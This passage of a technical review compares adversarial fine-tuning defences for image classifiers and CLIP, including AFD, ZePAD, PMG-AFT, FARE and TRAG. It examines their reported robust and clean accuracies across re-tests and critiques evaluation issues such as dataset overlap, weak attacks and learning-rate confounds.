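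The loss for an image x with label y is

$$L=-\alpha\ln P_{f_2}(y')-\beta\,d(f_1,f_2)-\ln P_{f_1}(y)+\gamma\,d(f_1,g_0(x))$$

where y′ is the wrong class to which the model gives the highest probability, and d is one minus the cosine similarity. The first term trains only D₂, to predict the wrong class. The second pushes f₁ away from f₂, and the third trains f₁ to predict the correct class. The last term is feature matching, with g₀(x) the frozen pre-trained model's features for the clean image. After training, D₁ merges with the classifier, since two successive linear layers are equivalent to one, and the user drops D₂. The two layers add about 4.5% to the parameters of a ResNet-18 during training.

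Unlike TWINS and AutoLoRa, AFD starts from a network with ordinary pre-training. An ablation on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 tests AFD's two main parts separately.

| Method | Clean (%) | PGD-20 (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial fine-tuning | 83.93 | 51.40 | 45.48 |
| With D₁ and D₂ only | 84.63 | 52.68 | 46.88 |
| With feature matching only | 84.61 | 51.71 | 46.81 |
| AFD (both) | 84.88 | 52.70 | 47.40 |

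Each part alone gained about 1.4 points under AutoAttack and both together gained 1.9, so their effects overlap.

The evidence that D₂ isolates corrupted features is weaker. Zhou and colleagues point out that f₂ gives lower clean accuracy than f₁, but this is to be expected because they trained D₂ to predict wrong classes. On CIFAR-100, f₂ still classified 58.2% of clean images correctly, compared with 65.7% for f₁.

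They attribute AFD's robustness to a narrower gap between clean and attacked features. AFD had the smallest gap (0.212), but the gap for plain fine-tuning was only slightly larger (0.236). ARREST, a rival method, had a gap about twice as large (0.453) but was slightly more robust than plain fine-tuning under AutoAttack. The size of the gap is therefore a poor predictor of robustness across these methods.

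### Keeping the clean branch after training

The defence ZePAD (Lei, Yang and Zhang, 2026, *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders*) goes further and uses a separate encoder for clean images. It adversarially fine-tunes two public encoders and trains a third on clean local data only. Each encoder has its own classifier, and ZePAD combines their predictions according to their confidence. The clean encoder should be more confident on clean images, and the other two on attacked ones. The clean and adversarial gradients are never combined, but the user has to run all three encoders on every image.

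Lei and colleagues tested ZePAD with public encoders from 11 self-supervised training methods. For encoders pre-trained on CIFAR-10, mean clean accuracy rose from 66.4% to 94.6% on SVHN, barely changed on CIFAR-10 (from 93.3% to 93.6%) and fell by 0.1 points on STL-10. The title's "zero sacrifice" does not hold for every encoder, as the largest drop on CIFAR-10 was 3.8 points.

The local encoder probably accounts for most of the clean accuracy. With public encoders pre-trained on a different dataset, the baseline reached 69.7% on CIFAR-10, while ZePAD reached 93.2%.

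ZePAD's robustness cannot be compared with the AutoAttack results above because its attacker creates perturbations from a public encoder without knowing the downstream task. An attacker with access to all three encoders could target them together, including the clean one, which has no adversarial training.

### Less overfitting or steadier optimisation

Most of the published results can't show whether AutoLoRa or AFD reduces overfitting. Xu and colleagues report each method's results from the checkpoint with the highest PGD-10 accuracy on the test images, which hides any later decline. Zhou and colleagues report results from the last epoch and say the fine-tuning methods they tested always performed best there. If so, AFD had no robust overfitting to prevent, and its gains must come from something else.

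Some of Xu and colleagues' results suggest a problem with optimisation instead. When they repeated their experiments with a ResNet-18 that had only ordinary pre-training, plain fine-tuning on CIFAR-100 reached 30.6% clean accuracy and 13.3% robust accuracy under PGD-10, compared with 56.4% and 27.2% for AutoLoRa. The plain model seems to have learned the task poorly rather than overfitted to it. The learning rate may explain part of this, because the rate listed for plain fine-tuning on CIFAR-100 is a tenth of AutoLoRa's starting rate.

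On DTD-57, no auxiliary branch made up for the lack of robust pre-training. All three methods had robust accuracy below 10% without it and between 23% and 28% with it.

Training changes that need no auxiliary branch can also help. *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* (2025) finds that ordinarily pre-trained networks are slow to adapt to the new task under adversarial fine-tuning, and eases the problem by scheduling the perturbation budget. It attributes the slow adaptation to differences in the shape of the clean and robust loss surfaces near the pre-trained weights, but leaves open whether slow adaptation is the only cause.

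*Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning* (Hua, Gu and colleagues, 2023) starts from a robust network and trains the new classification layer against attacks before fine-tuning. Compared with a random starting layer, this raised robust accuracy by an average of 2.4 points across five datasets. The researchers also report higher accuracy than TWINS and AutoLoRa, but they used a Swin Transformer instead of a ResNet-50, so the comparison doesn't isolate the method's effect.

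Training without a branch tests gradient separation more directly. *ExGrad* (Ye, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trained networks from scratch on CIFAR-10 with a weighted sum of three gradients. One comes from clean images, one from attacked images, and one from attacked images after a small harmful shift of the weights. The third is the basis of an existing method, adversarial weight perturbation (AWP). The three coefficients add up to 1, and a negative coefficient subtracts its gradient.

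| Coefficient of the clean gradient | Clean (%) | PGD-20 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 84.91 | 55.53 |
| 0 | 83.27 | 56.44 |
| −0.1 | 81.81 | 57.12 |
| −0.2 | 81.17 | 57.40 |

Removing the clean gradient raised robust accuracy by 0.9 points and lowered clean accuracy by 1.6, and subtracting it moved both further in the same directions. If the clean gradient had mainly destabilised training, removing it should not have lowered clean accuracy so steadily. Some of the robustness may also be specific to PGD. In a comparison of the full method with AWP, one setting of ExGrad was 2.5 points more robust under PGD-20 but 0.4 points less robust under AutoAttack.

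Ye and colleagues also ran a control that the AutoLoRa paper lacks. Changing the mixture of gradients alters both the length and the direction of each update, so they rescaled every update to the length of AWP's. With this rescaling, robust accuracy under PGD-20 at the same setting fell only from 58.95% to 58.65%, so most of the gain came from the change in direction. Their training curves show little evidence that subtracting the clean gradient reduces overfitting, since AWP alone had already removed much of the late decline.

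To tell the two effects apart for a trained branch, researchers would need to compare runs with and without it at the same robust accuracy on the training images. Suppose both runs reach 60% on those images. If the run with the branch scores 52% on attacked test images and the other scores 48%, the branch has reduced overfitting. If both score 48% but the run with the branch reaches that score in half the epochs, or more consistently across learning rates and random seeds, the branch has only made optimisation easier. The TWINS and AutoLoRa papers plot robust accuracy during training on the test images but not on the training images, so their results don't allow this comparison.

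## Results on held-out datasets

To test how well robustness transfers, researchers fine-tune CLIP on one dataset and evaluate it on about 15 others without further training. They build the prompts from each held-out dataset's class names and use white-box attacks, computing a new perturbation for every test image. The main result is the mean accuracy over all the datasets, weighted equally.

Many published results for auxiliary branches come from the researchers who designed them. Three later papers retested several branches side by side after fine-tuning on ImageNet. Each paper also introduced its own method, so its comparisons among older methods are more trustworthy than the advantage it reports for its own.

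### What "held-out" leaves open

A dataset not used in fine-tuning can still share its classes with ImageNet. ImageNet-R (artworks, toys and other renditions) and ImageNet-S (sketches) contain only ImageNet classes, yet Schlarmann and colleagues count both as zero-shot datasets. The labelled images in STL-10 came from ImageNet.

Overlap between ImageNet's classes and those of the held-out dataset seems to matter. ImageNet includes more than 100 breeds of dog, and Oxford Pets consists of 37 breeds of cat and dog. In tests by Xing and colleagues, TeCoA trained on ImageNet was more robust on Oxford Pets than plain AdvFLYP trained on web pairs (60.7% against 56.7%). On Stanford Cars, whose classes are makes and models that ImageNet hardly covers, TeCoA was much less robust (13.1% against 23.8%). The web pairs may also contain more pictures of cars, which could help explain this gap.

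Datasets can influence a comparison unequally even when the mean weights them equally. Four collections of everyday objects and pets (STL-10, Caltech-101, Caltech-256 and Oxford Pets) account for 57% of TeCoA's robust accuracy summed over the 14 datasets. Doubling TeCoA's robust accuracy on aircraft, from 4.9% to 9.7%, would raise the mean by only 0.35 points.

Held-out datasets can also influence the choice of settings. Schlarmann and colleagues chose FARE's learning rate partly by its clean accuracy on the zero-shot datasets they later used for their main results. Xing and colleagues avoided this by using accuracy on TinyImageNet to decide when to stop training, but all 200 of its classes come from ImageNet. TinyImageNet does test transfer for AdvFLYP, which doesn't train on ImageNet. If a method does train on ImageNet, its accuracy on TinyImageNet may keep rising after its accuracy on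 flowers or satellite images has begun to fall. If Xing and colleagues used the same stopping rule for the older methods, they may have trained those methods too long.

### Three re-tests after fine-tuning on ImageNet

Xing and colleagues fine-tuned ViT-B/32 at 1/255. Robust accuracy in the table is the mean over 14 held-out datasets and three attacks (PGD, CW and AutoAttack).

| Method | Robust (%) | Clean (%) |
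|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 2.35 | 62.03 |
| TeCoA | 33.00 | 51.35 |
| PMG-AFT | 34.87 | 54.25 |
| TGA-ZSR | 25.41 | 53.28 |
| FARE | 22.08 | 59.45 |
| AdvFLYP | 35.61 | 54.27 |
| AdvFLYP with matching terms | 38.39 | 55.84 |

PMG-AFT beat TeCoA by 1.9 points in robust accuracy and 2.9 points in clean accuracy, well below its leads of 5.0 and 8.7 points in the original tests on TinyImageNet. It had higher robust accuracy on 13 of the 14 datasets. Robust accuracy was 64% of clean accuracy for both methods, so, as in the original tests, PMG-AFT classified more images correctly, but its correct answers were no harder for an attack to change.

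*Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* re-tested older methods on the same architecture at 2/255, training each with its own published settings. The published means include ImageNet, so the table lists ImageNet separately and gives recalculated means for the other 15 datasets.

| Method | Robust, ImageNet (%) | Robust, 15 others (%) | Clean, ImageNet (%) | Clean, 15 others (%) |
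|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 0.3 | 0.4 | 61.9 | 65.9 |
| TeCoA | 23.3 | 26.5 | 55.7 | 48.8 |
| PMG-AFT | 32.1 | 32.0 | 61.2 | 53.6 |
| FARE | 23.8 | 29.7 | 56.9 | 57.1 |
| TGA-ZSR | 38.7 | 28.7 | 70.5 | 51.4 |
| QT-AFT | 24.4 | 30.2 | 55.1 | 56.1 |
| AGFT | 32.8 | 33.7 | 59.9 | 56.1 |
| TRAG | 41.5 | 34.7 | 71.2 | 58.8 |

Across all 16 datasets, PMG-AFT led TeCoA by 5.7 points in robust accuracy and 4.9 points in clean accuracy. Excluding ImageNet changes these leads little, but it reduces TRAG's lead over AGFT in robust accuracy from 1.5 points to 1.0 and its lead over FARE in clean accuracy from 2.5 points to 1.7.

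PMG-AFT's results on the fine-tuning dataset also differ from the original ones. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned on TinyImageNet and found it less robust than TeCoA there but more robust on other datasets, as expected of a method that reduces overfitting. In this re-test, which used ImageNet for fine-tuning, it beat TeCoA by 8.9 points of robust accuracy on ImageNet and by 5.5 on the other datasets. This looks like a general improvement in training rather than less specialisation to the fine-tuning dataset.

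The size of PMG-AFT's lead depends heavily on the model. The same paper reports the comparison for other budgets and architectures, again averaged over 16 datasets.

| Model | Budget | PMG-AFT's robust lead over TeCoA (points) | Clean lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 1/255 | 4.3 | 3.3 |
| ViT-B/32 | 2/255 | 5.7 | 4.9 |
| ViT-B/32 | 3/255 | 3.8 | 3.4 |
| ViT-B/32 | 4/255 | 3.6 | 4.6 |
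| ViT-B/16 | 2/255 | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| ViT-L/14 | 2/255 | 3.4 | −0.3 |
| ResNet-101 | 2/255 | 11.2 | 15.4 |

The lead on ResNet-101 is so large because TeCoA did unusually badly there, with a clean accuracy of 31.7%. TeCoA's settings may not suit that architecture.

*Quality Text, Robust Vision*, which introduced QT-AFT, reports a third re-test, using ViT-B/16, a budget of 4/255 and AutoAttack. The 16 held-out datasets include PCAM's tissue scans, which have an outsized effect on the results.

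| Method | Robust, ImageNet (%) | Robust, 16 others (%) | Robust, without PCAM (%) | Clean, ImageNet (%) | Clean, 16 others (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 32.8 | 21.8 | 21.8 | 63.3 | 43.3 |
| PMG-AFT | 30.1 | 23.6 | 21.9 | 55.6 | 43.1 |
| TGA-ZSR | 31.1 | 10.3 | 10.9 | 83.4 | 51.1 |
| FARE | 20.0 | 22.4 | 20.7 | 50.6 | 50.3 |
| QT-AFT | 19.6 | 25.8 | 24.6 | 51.9 | 51.6 |

PMG-AFT's lead over TeCoA in mean robust accuracy is 1.8 points with PCAM and 0.1 without it. On PCAM, where guessing gives 50%, PMG-AFT classified 48.0% of clean scans and 47.7% of attacked ones correctly. A model that gives the same answer for nearly every scan would produce similar figures, and the attack would have little effect on its accuracy. TeCoA reached 57.9% on clean scans, so it had learned or kept something useful, but the attack reduced its accuracy to 20.5%. Most of PMG-AFT's lead in the mean therefore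 comes from a dataset on which it does no better than guessing. Including PCAM also reverses the order of FARE and TeCoA in this table, and PCAM accounts for nearly all of the half-point lead over TeCoA that Schlarmann and colleagues report for FARE at 4/255.

QT-AFT's accuracies on DTD, a texture dataset, are less precise than they look. QT-AFT reports running AutoAttack on 1,000 random images from each dataset, but its DTD accuracies are all multiples of 1/96. The test probably used only 96 DTD images, which gives a standard error of about four percentage points.

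The re-tests differ most on FARE's robustness. At a budget of 1/255, FARE was 10.9 points behind TeCoA in Xing and colleagues' tests but slightly ahead in the TRAG paper (38.7% against 38.4%). The training attack is a likely cause, because Xing and colleagues describe only two-step PGD for training, whereas FARE's own recipe uses ten steps. If they trained FARE with two steps, the attack may have been too weak to make it very robust, which would also explain its high clean accuracy.

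### ImageNet and its variants

Datasets that share ImageNet's classes but not its image style give a more direct test for overfitting. Xing and colleagues used four, including ImageNet-A, which contains photographs that standard models misclassify, and ObjectNet, which shows objects at odd angles and in unusual places. All of ImageNet-A's classes are in ImageNet, but only 113 of ObjectNet's 313 are. The table compares PMG-AFT, fine-tuned on ImageNet, with AdvFLYP, fine-tuned on web pairs with the matching terms. The attack is ten-step PGD at 1/255.

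| Test images | CLIP, robust (%) | PMG-AFT, robust (%) | AdvFLYP, robust (%) | CLIP, clean (%) | PMG-AFT, clean (%) | AdvFLYP, clean (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1.14 | 39.42 | 31.15 | 59.75 | 61.74 | 52.43 |
| ImageNet-R | 6.32 | 40.95 | 42.45 | 65.10 | 59.94 | 60.40 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.09 | 3.01 | 4.04 | 29.71 | 12.32 | 13.32 |
| ImageNet-S | 5.08 | 25.07 | 25.36 | 39.47 | 36.91 | 37.07 |
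| ObjectNet | 0.12 | 9.61 | 10.72 | 33.28 | 21.47 | 22.36 |

On ImageNet itself, PMG-AFT was 8.3 points more robust than AdvFLYP and 9.3 points more accurate on clean images. On the four ImageNet variants, it was slightly worse on both measures. Its advantage therefore did not extend even to other images of the same classes. This is good evidence that overfitting to the dataset remains when a frozen model supervises the predictions.

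PMG-AFT's fall from 29.7% to 12.3% on clean ImageNet-A images is weaker evidence of overfitting, though it looks more dramatic, because AdvFLYP fell almost as far, to 13.3%, without ever training on ImageNet. Adversarial fine-tuning seems to lower accuracy on difficult photographs whichever data it uses. The original CLIP classifies many of these photographs correctly, but perhaps only by a narrow margin, so a small loss of detail could change its answer.

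Schlarmann and colleagues found a similar pattern for TeCoA, using the larger ViT-L/14 at 2/255. Fine-tuning raised clean accuracy on ImageNet from 74.9% to 80.2% but lowered the mean on 13 other datasets from 73.1% to 60.0%. Under attack, TeCoA beat FARE by 16.2 points on ImageNet but by only 0.5 points on the other datasets, so hardly any of the robustness advantage from class labels carried over.

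Newer methods have not removed the problem. In the TRAG paper's tests, TRAG was 9.3 points more accurate than the original CLIP on clean ImageNet images but 7.0 points less accurate on the other datasets. The dataset gap defined earlier measures this poorly because it subtracts the original CLIP's robust accuracy, which is close to zero on every dataset and so doesn't correct for differences in difficulty. A better measure is a model's robust accuracy divided by the original CLIP's clean accuracy on the same images. By that measure, TRAG reached 67% on ImageNet and 53% on the other datasets, while TGA-ZSR reached 63% and 44%. PMG-AFT was more even, at 52% and 49%. FARE, which uses no labels, did better on the other datasets (45%) than on ImageNet (38%).

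### Retrieval with captions

CLIP is also used for image-to-text retrieval, in which the model ranks a large set of captions for each picture. Recall at 1 is the share of pictures for which a correct caption comes first. The TRAG paper fine-tuned ViT-B/16 and two other image-text models, CoCa and SigLIP, on CC3M, a collection of about three million captioned web pictures, and tested them on two other collections, Flickr30k and COCO. The table gives recall at 1 for ViT-B/16, with PGD at 2/255 as the attack.

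| Method | Flickr30k, clean (%) | Flickr30k, attacked (%) | COCO, clean (%) | COCO, attacked (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 82.6 | 0.3 | 53.2 | 0.1 |
| TeCoA | 69.2 | 45.0 | 41.3 | 21.9 |
| PMG-AFT | 76.0 | 54.7 | 45.6 | 29.7 |
| FARE | 78.7 | 52.5 | 45.0 | 25.7 |
| TGA-ZSR | 75.1 | 49.3 | 45.9 | 25.6 |
| QT-AFT | 80.6 | 55.1 | 46.1 | 28.1 |
| AGFT | 77.2 | 56.8 | 45.8 | 29.8 |
| AdvFLYP | 75.9 | 54.0 | 44.6 | 27.4 |
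| TRAG | 81.1 | 58.7 | 49.2 | 31.0 |

Every method with a frozen model beat TeCoA on all four measures. PMG-AFT also beat TeCoA with CoCa and SigLIP, on both datasets and in both image-to-text and text-to-image retrieval. The frozen copy is therefore useful with captions as well as class names. However, all the methods had trained on captioned images before the test, so this is not distant transfer.

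Tests of the same CC3M models cast some doubt on AdvFLYP's lead over PMG-AFT. AdvFLYP led in Xing and colleagues' tests, but it had been trained on web image-text pairs and PMG-AFT on ImageNet. The TRAG paper compared ViT-B/16 versions trained on the same captioned images. Across its 16 classification datasets, PMG-AFT had a mean robust accuracy of 32.5% and AdvFLYP 29.0%, although AdvFLYP's clean accuracy was still 1.5 points higher.

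### Captioning and question answering

LLaVA poses a harder test because its language model was trained on the outputs of the original CLIP encoder. The TRAG paper fine-tuned ViT-L/14 on ImageNet with each method and put each resulting encoder into LLaVA without adapting the rest. CIDEr measures how closely a caption matches human-written ones, and VQAv2 and TextVQA are sets of questions about pictures. "Attacked" refers to a combined attack at 2/255.

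| Method | COCO captions, clean (CIDEr) | COCO captions, attacked (CIDEr) | VQAv2, clean (%) | VQAv2, attacked (%) | TextVQA, clean (%) | TextVQA, attacked (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 101.9 | 40.4 | 65.6 | 40.9 | 24.5 | 13.3 |
| PMG-AFT | 93.1 | 35.8 | 62.8 | 39.1 | 24.1 | 12.6 |
| TGA-ZSR | 100.1 | 42.1 | 63.1 | 41.5 | 23.7 | 13.3 |
| AGFT | 102.9 | 38.4 | 63.9 | 39.5 | 26.1 | 14.1 |
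| FARE | 115.7 | 70.1 | 67.9 | 50.7 | 32.4 | 20.9 |
| QT-AFT | 117.9 | 71.3 | 68.4 | 49.9 | 32.3 | 19.8 |
| TRAG | 116.2 | 73.5 | 69.3 | 51.1 | 32.7 | 21.0 |

PMG-AFT did worse than TeCoA in every column, even though its same ViT-L/14 encoder had been 3.4 points more robust than TeCoA's in zero-shot classification. Robustness in zero-shot classification therefore does not reliably predict robustness in captioning. FARE beat TeCoA by 14 CIDEr points on clean images and 30 on attacked ones.

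Schlarmann and colleagues had also found that FARE scored higher than TeCoA in their own tests of LLaVA, by 11.5 points on clean pictures and 9.4 under attack at 2/255. FARE also scored higher on clean COCO pictures in OpenFlamingo, which uses a different language model (79.1 against 73.5). They then tested LLaVA for hallucinated objects by asking whether particular objects were present in a picture. The mean F1 score, which reflects both missed objects and false reports, was 84.5 with the original CLIP, 80.8 with FARE and 75.9 with TeCoA.

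### Are class names to blame?

The four methods with the lowest caption scores (TeCoA, PMG-AFT, TGA-ZSR and AGFT) all compare images with a fixed list of ImageNet class names. This fits Schlarmann and colleagues' objection to training against a fixed set of prompts. A caption may mention a colour, an action or the background, none of which helps tell ImageNet's classes apart. PMG-AFT's frozen model offers little protection for these details because it supervises probabilities over the same names.

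The QT-AFT paper tests the effect of the texts more directly by replacing its captions with ImageNet class names. The table again shows robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255.

| Text added to feature matching | Robust, ImageNet (%) | Robust, 15 others without PCAM (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (FARE) | 20.0 | 20.7 |
| Class names | 26.9 | 22.2 |
| Captions | 19.6 | 24.6 |

Class names helped most on the dataset they came from, while captions helped only on other datasets. This pattern supports the view that supervision with class names ties robustness to the fine-tuning dataset.

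TRAG's captioning results are evidence against blaming class names alone. TRAG was trained on ImageNet labels with TeCoA's loss and took its anchor texts from ImageNet's class names, yet it came close to QT-AFT on clean captions and did best under attack. Unlike PMG-AFT, it also penalises drift in the embedding. A better explanation is that class names harm captioning when no other loss term preserves the details they leave out.

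Schlarmann and colleagues' argument about embedding length is less convincing for LLaVA. TRAG scales embeddings to length 1 before measuring drift, so it doesn't directly control their length. LLaVA uses the image patch outputs from the encoder's second-last layer, whereas FARE's loss constrains a single summary vector at the end. Schlarmann and colleagues found no improvement from including all the outputs in the loss. Matching the summary vector apparently keeps the earlier outputs usable too, but the paper gives no theoretical guarantee of this.

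### How much of the gain survives equal tuning

TeCoA does better with Schlarmann and colleagues' settings than with its original ones. A comparison with the original version can therefore make gains from better training settings look like they come from an auxiliary branch.

Two papers report opposite rankings of FARE and TeCoA on robustness. The TRAG paper compared them on ViT-L/14 at 2/255, with each method trained using its own settings, and FARE was 5.0 points more robust. Schlarmann and colleagues used the same architecture and budget but trained both methods with the same settings, and TeCoA was 1.6 points more robust when the mean includes ImageNet, as the TRAG paper's does. The papers used somewhat different datasets and attack lengths, but these differences are unlikely to explain a gap of more than six points between their results.

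The learning rate alone can have as large an effect as an auxiliary branch. Schlarmann and colleagues fine-tuned ViT-B/32 with FARE at 4/255 and tried two learning rates.

| Learning rate | Robust at 2/255, ImageNet (%) | Robust at 2/255, 13 others (%) | Clean, ImageNet (%) | Clean, 13 others (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 34.2 | 33.3 | 51.7 | 44.4 |
| 0.00001 | 29.6 | 33.7 | 51.1 | 48.6 |

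The lower learning rate reduced robustness on ImageNet by 4.6 points and raised clean accuracy on the other datasets by 4.2 points. Wang and colleagues saw a similar trade-off on TinyImageNet when they added their frozen model to TeCoA. This similarity makes it more plausible that a lower learning rate could provide part of PMG-AFT's benefit, but the learning-rate experiment used FARE, and TeCoA may respond differently.

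Xing and colleagues come closest to testing PMG-AFT on equal terms, because they treat it as TeCoA plus one prediction-matching term. Even there, its gains of 1.9 and 2.9 points can't be credited entirely to the frozen model, since the term also includes L_clean. In the QT-AFT paper, whose stated recipe resembles the improved TeCoA recipe, PMG-AFT had no lead over TeCoA in clean accuracy and, with PCAM excluded, almost none in robust accuracy. If both methods used that recipe, the better settings removed the benefit of the auxiliary branch.

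TRAG's robust lead over FARE also came mostly from its recipe, as the common pipeline showed.

FARE's advantage on clean images is much more stable. Its lead over TeCoA on held-out datasets was 7.0 points in Schlarmann and colleagues' tests at 2/255, 8.1 in Xing and colleagues' tests, 8.3 in the TRAG paper with ViT-B/32, and 7.0 in the QT-AFT paper. These tests differ in architecture, budget and training settings. Schlarmann and colleagues used the same recipe for both methods, but they chose it by tuning FARE and did not tune TeCoA separately.

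## Results under held-out attacks

Most of the robust accuracies so far come from attacks similar to the one used in training. These attacks change pixels within the training budget to raise a classification loss. A held-out attack may take more steps, maximise another loss, as CW does, or combine several searches, as AutoAttack does. Such attacks search the same permitted images more thoroughly, so they test for false robustness. Other held-out attacks test for narrow robustness by permitting changes that training did not cover, such as a larger budget, another distance measure or altered text.

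The table orders the tests by how much they differ from the training attack and shows which ones appear in the main experiments of four papers on auxiliary branches.

| Test | PMG-AFT | TGA-ZSR | AdvFLYP | TRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More PGD steps | 10 steps | 100 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
| Another loss | Only within AutoAttack | CW | CW | Targeted logit loss |
| AutoAttack | Yes | Yes, on a different model | Yes | Two of its four attacks |
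| Budget larger than in training | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Another distance measure | No | No | No | No |
| Text, or text and image together | No | No | No | Yes |
| Attack designed against the method | No | No | No | No |

All the image attacks in these experiments cap the largest change to any pixel, so the results don't show how the models would perform under an L2 attack.

### PMG-AFT under AutoAttack

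Wang and colleagues ran the standard AutoAttack at 1/255 on the models they had fine-tuned on TinyImageNet. PMG-AFT's mean accuracy over 16 datasets fell from 31.95% under ten-step PGD to 17.91% under AutoAttack, and TeCoA's fell from 26.96% to 10.33%.

Later tests found no such drop. *Text-Guided Attention is All You Need for Zero-Shot Robustness in Vision-Language Models* (Yu, Zhang and Xu, 2024), which introduced TGA-ZSR, re-tested both methods with the same architecture, fine-tuning dataset and 16 test datasets. Xing and colleagues fine-tuned on ImageNet and tested on 14 other datasets.

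| Tests by | Model | PGD (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Original CLIP | 17.38 | 1.74 |
| | TeCoA | 26.96 | 10.33 |
| | PMG-AFT | 31.95 | 17.91 |
| Yu and colleagues | Original CLIP | 4.90 | 0.09 |
| | TeCoA | 28.06 | 26.55 |
| | PMG-AFT | 32.51 | 30.78 |
| Xing and colleagues | Original CLIP | 3.06 | 0.05 |
| | TeCoA | 33.77 | 32.17 |
| | PMG-AFT | 35.85 | 33.89 |

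In the re-tests, the accuracy of TeCoA and PMG-AFT was less than two points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD. In the original tests, it was 14 to 17 points lower.

The undefended CLIP's high score had already suggested that the original PGD attack was weak. The choice of datasets doesn't explain the score, because on the 13 datasets that all three papers share, CLIP's mean was 16.9% in the original tests, 5.9% in Yu and colleagues' tests and 3.3% in Xing and colleagues' tests. The number of steps doesn't explain it either, because Xing and colleagues also used ten.

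On the tissue scans in PCAM, the original CLIP classified 53.4% of clean images correctly. Its accuracy was 51.6% under Wang and colleagues' PGD attack and 0.2% under AutoAttack. Harmful perturbations therefore existed for nearly every scan that CLIP had classified correctly, and PGD missed almost all of them.

The formulas printed in the PMG-AFT paper differ from standard PGD on CLIP in two ways: they leave out the temperature and the sign function. The missing temperature can't explain the result on PCAM. With two classes, the loss depends only on the gap g between the image's similarity to the correct class and its similarity to the other:

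$$L=\ln\big(1+e^{-g/\tau}\big),\qquad \nabla_x L=-\frac{1}{\tau}\cdot\frac{1}{1+e^{g/\tau}}\,\nabla_x g$$

The temperature τ changes the length of the gradient but not the sign of any entry, so an attack that uses only the signs would take the same steps at any temperature. The original attack was most effective on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, and left CLIP with only 0.4% accuracy, even though a missing temperature should weaken the attack more when there are many classes, by making it push towards the average wrong class instead of the nearest one.

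The missing sign function explains the PCAM results better. Without it, each pixel changes in proportion to its gradient, so the steps can be much smaller than the perturbation budget. But this doesn't easily explain why the attack succeeded on TinyImageNet, and the formulas may just be shorthand for what the released code does. The evidence that the attack was weak is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any particular cause.

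A weak attack during training would also have produced less robust models. Under AutoAttack, PMG-AFT had 17.9% accuracy in the original tests and 30.8% in those of Yu and colleagues. The original AutoAttack runs were apparently not harsher, because the undefended CLIP scored higher in them. The two groups' models must therefore differ, but the cause could be either a weak training attack or the learning rate, which Yu and colleagues set twice as high. The two PGD means for PMG-AFT agree closely only by coincidence. Its robust accuracy on TinyImageNet was 14.8% in the original tests and 47.1% in the re-test, while on CIFAR-10 it was 67.0% in the original tests and 46.0% in the re-test.

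PMG-AFT remained more accurate than TeCoA under AutoAttack in all three papers, by 7.6, 4.2 and 1.7 points. After fine-tuning on TinyImageNet, its correct answers also seem to have been harder to overturn than TeCoA's, which qualifies the earlier finding that they were no harder to overturn. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 32% of clean accuracy for PMG-AFT and 22% for TeCoA in the original tests, and 66% and 58% in those of Yu and colleagues. After fine-tuning on ImageNet, the shares were almost equal, at 62% and 63%.

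Some of the original AutoAttack figures for TeCoA look doubtful. On SUN397, a dataset of scene images, its reported accuracy was 19.2% under PGD but 0.2% under AutoAttack. When Yu and colleagues re-tested it, accuracy was 19.7% under PGD and 17.4% under AutoAttack.

### Stronger searches within the same budget

Xing and colleagues provide the most complete comparison of attacks at the training budget. Their test attacks increase the cross-entropy over class names or, for CW, a loss based on logits, regardless of the loss used to train each method. FARE trains against an attack on embeddings and AdvFLYP against an attack on a contrastive loss, so even PGD tests both methods with a loss that their training attacks did not use. The figures are means over 14 held-out datasets at 1/255.

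| Method | PGD-10 (%) | CW (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 33.77 | 33.04 | 32.17 |
| PMG-AFT | 35.85 | 34.87 | 33.89 |
| FARE | 21.92 | 23.35 | 20.97 |
| TGA-ZSR | 37.93 | 38.24 | 0.07 |
| AdvFLYP | 35.99 | 35.90 | 34.94 |
| AdvFLYP with matching terms | 39.15 | 38.30 | 37.74 |

Every method except TGA-ZSR lost between one and two points from PGD to AutoAttack, and the ranking stayed the same. Training with two-step PGD was evidently enough to produce robustness that holds up against a much stronger attack. The auxiliary branches did not close the gap between the PGD and AutoAttack results, or widen it much.

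The comparison by Yu and colleagues agrees for TeCoA and PMG-AFT, but FARE's mean accuracy rose from 18.3% under 100-step PGD to 19.8% under AutoAttack. On TinyImageNet, it rose from 23.9% to 28.6%. A stronger attack shouldn't leave accuracy nearly five points higher. Either the two tests used different versions of FARE or one of the attacks did not work properly.

### Why TGA-ZSR's results disagree

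In Xing and colleagues' tests, TGA-ZSR beat PMG-AFT under PGD and CW but scored 0.07% under AutoAttack, no better than undefended CLIP. They don't explain this score, and other tests of TGA-ZSR found nothing similar. The TRAG paper used two of AutoAttack's four attacks, both PGD variants.

| Tests by | Fine-tuning dataset | Budget | Attack | TGA-ZSR (%) | PMG-AFT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | TinyImageNet | 1/255 | PGD-100 | 42.09 | 32.51 |
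| Yu and colleagues | TinyImageNet | 1/255 | CW | 40.50 | 31.07 |
| Yu and colleagues | TinyImageNet | 1/255 | AutoAttack | 30.86 | 30.78 |
| Xing and colleagues | ImageNet | 1/255 | AutoAttack | 0.07 | 33.89 |
| TRAG paper | ImageNet | 1/255 | Two of four | 37.66 | 42.72 |
| TRAG paper | ImageNet | 2/255 | Two of four | 29.32 | 31.99 |

The TRAG paper's result at 1/255 comes from the setup closest to the one that produced the 0.07%, with the same architecture, fine-tuning dataset and budget. TGA-ZSR also kept far more than 0.07% accuracy in the QT-AFT paper's AutoAttack test, even at 4/255.

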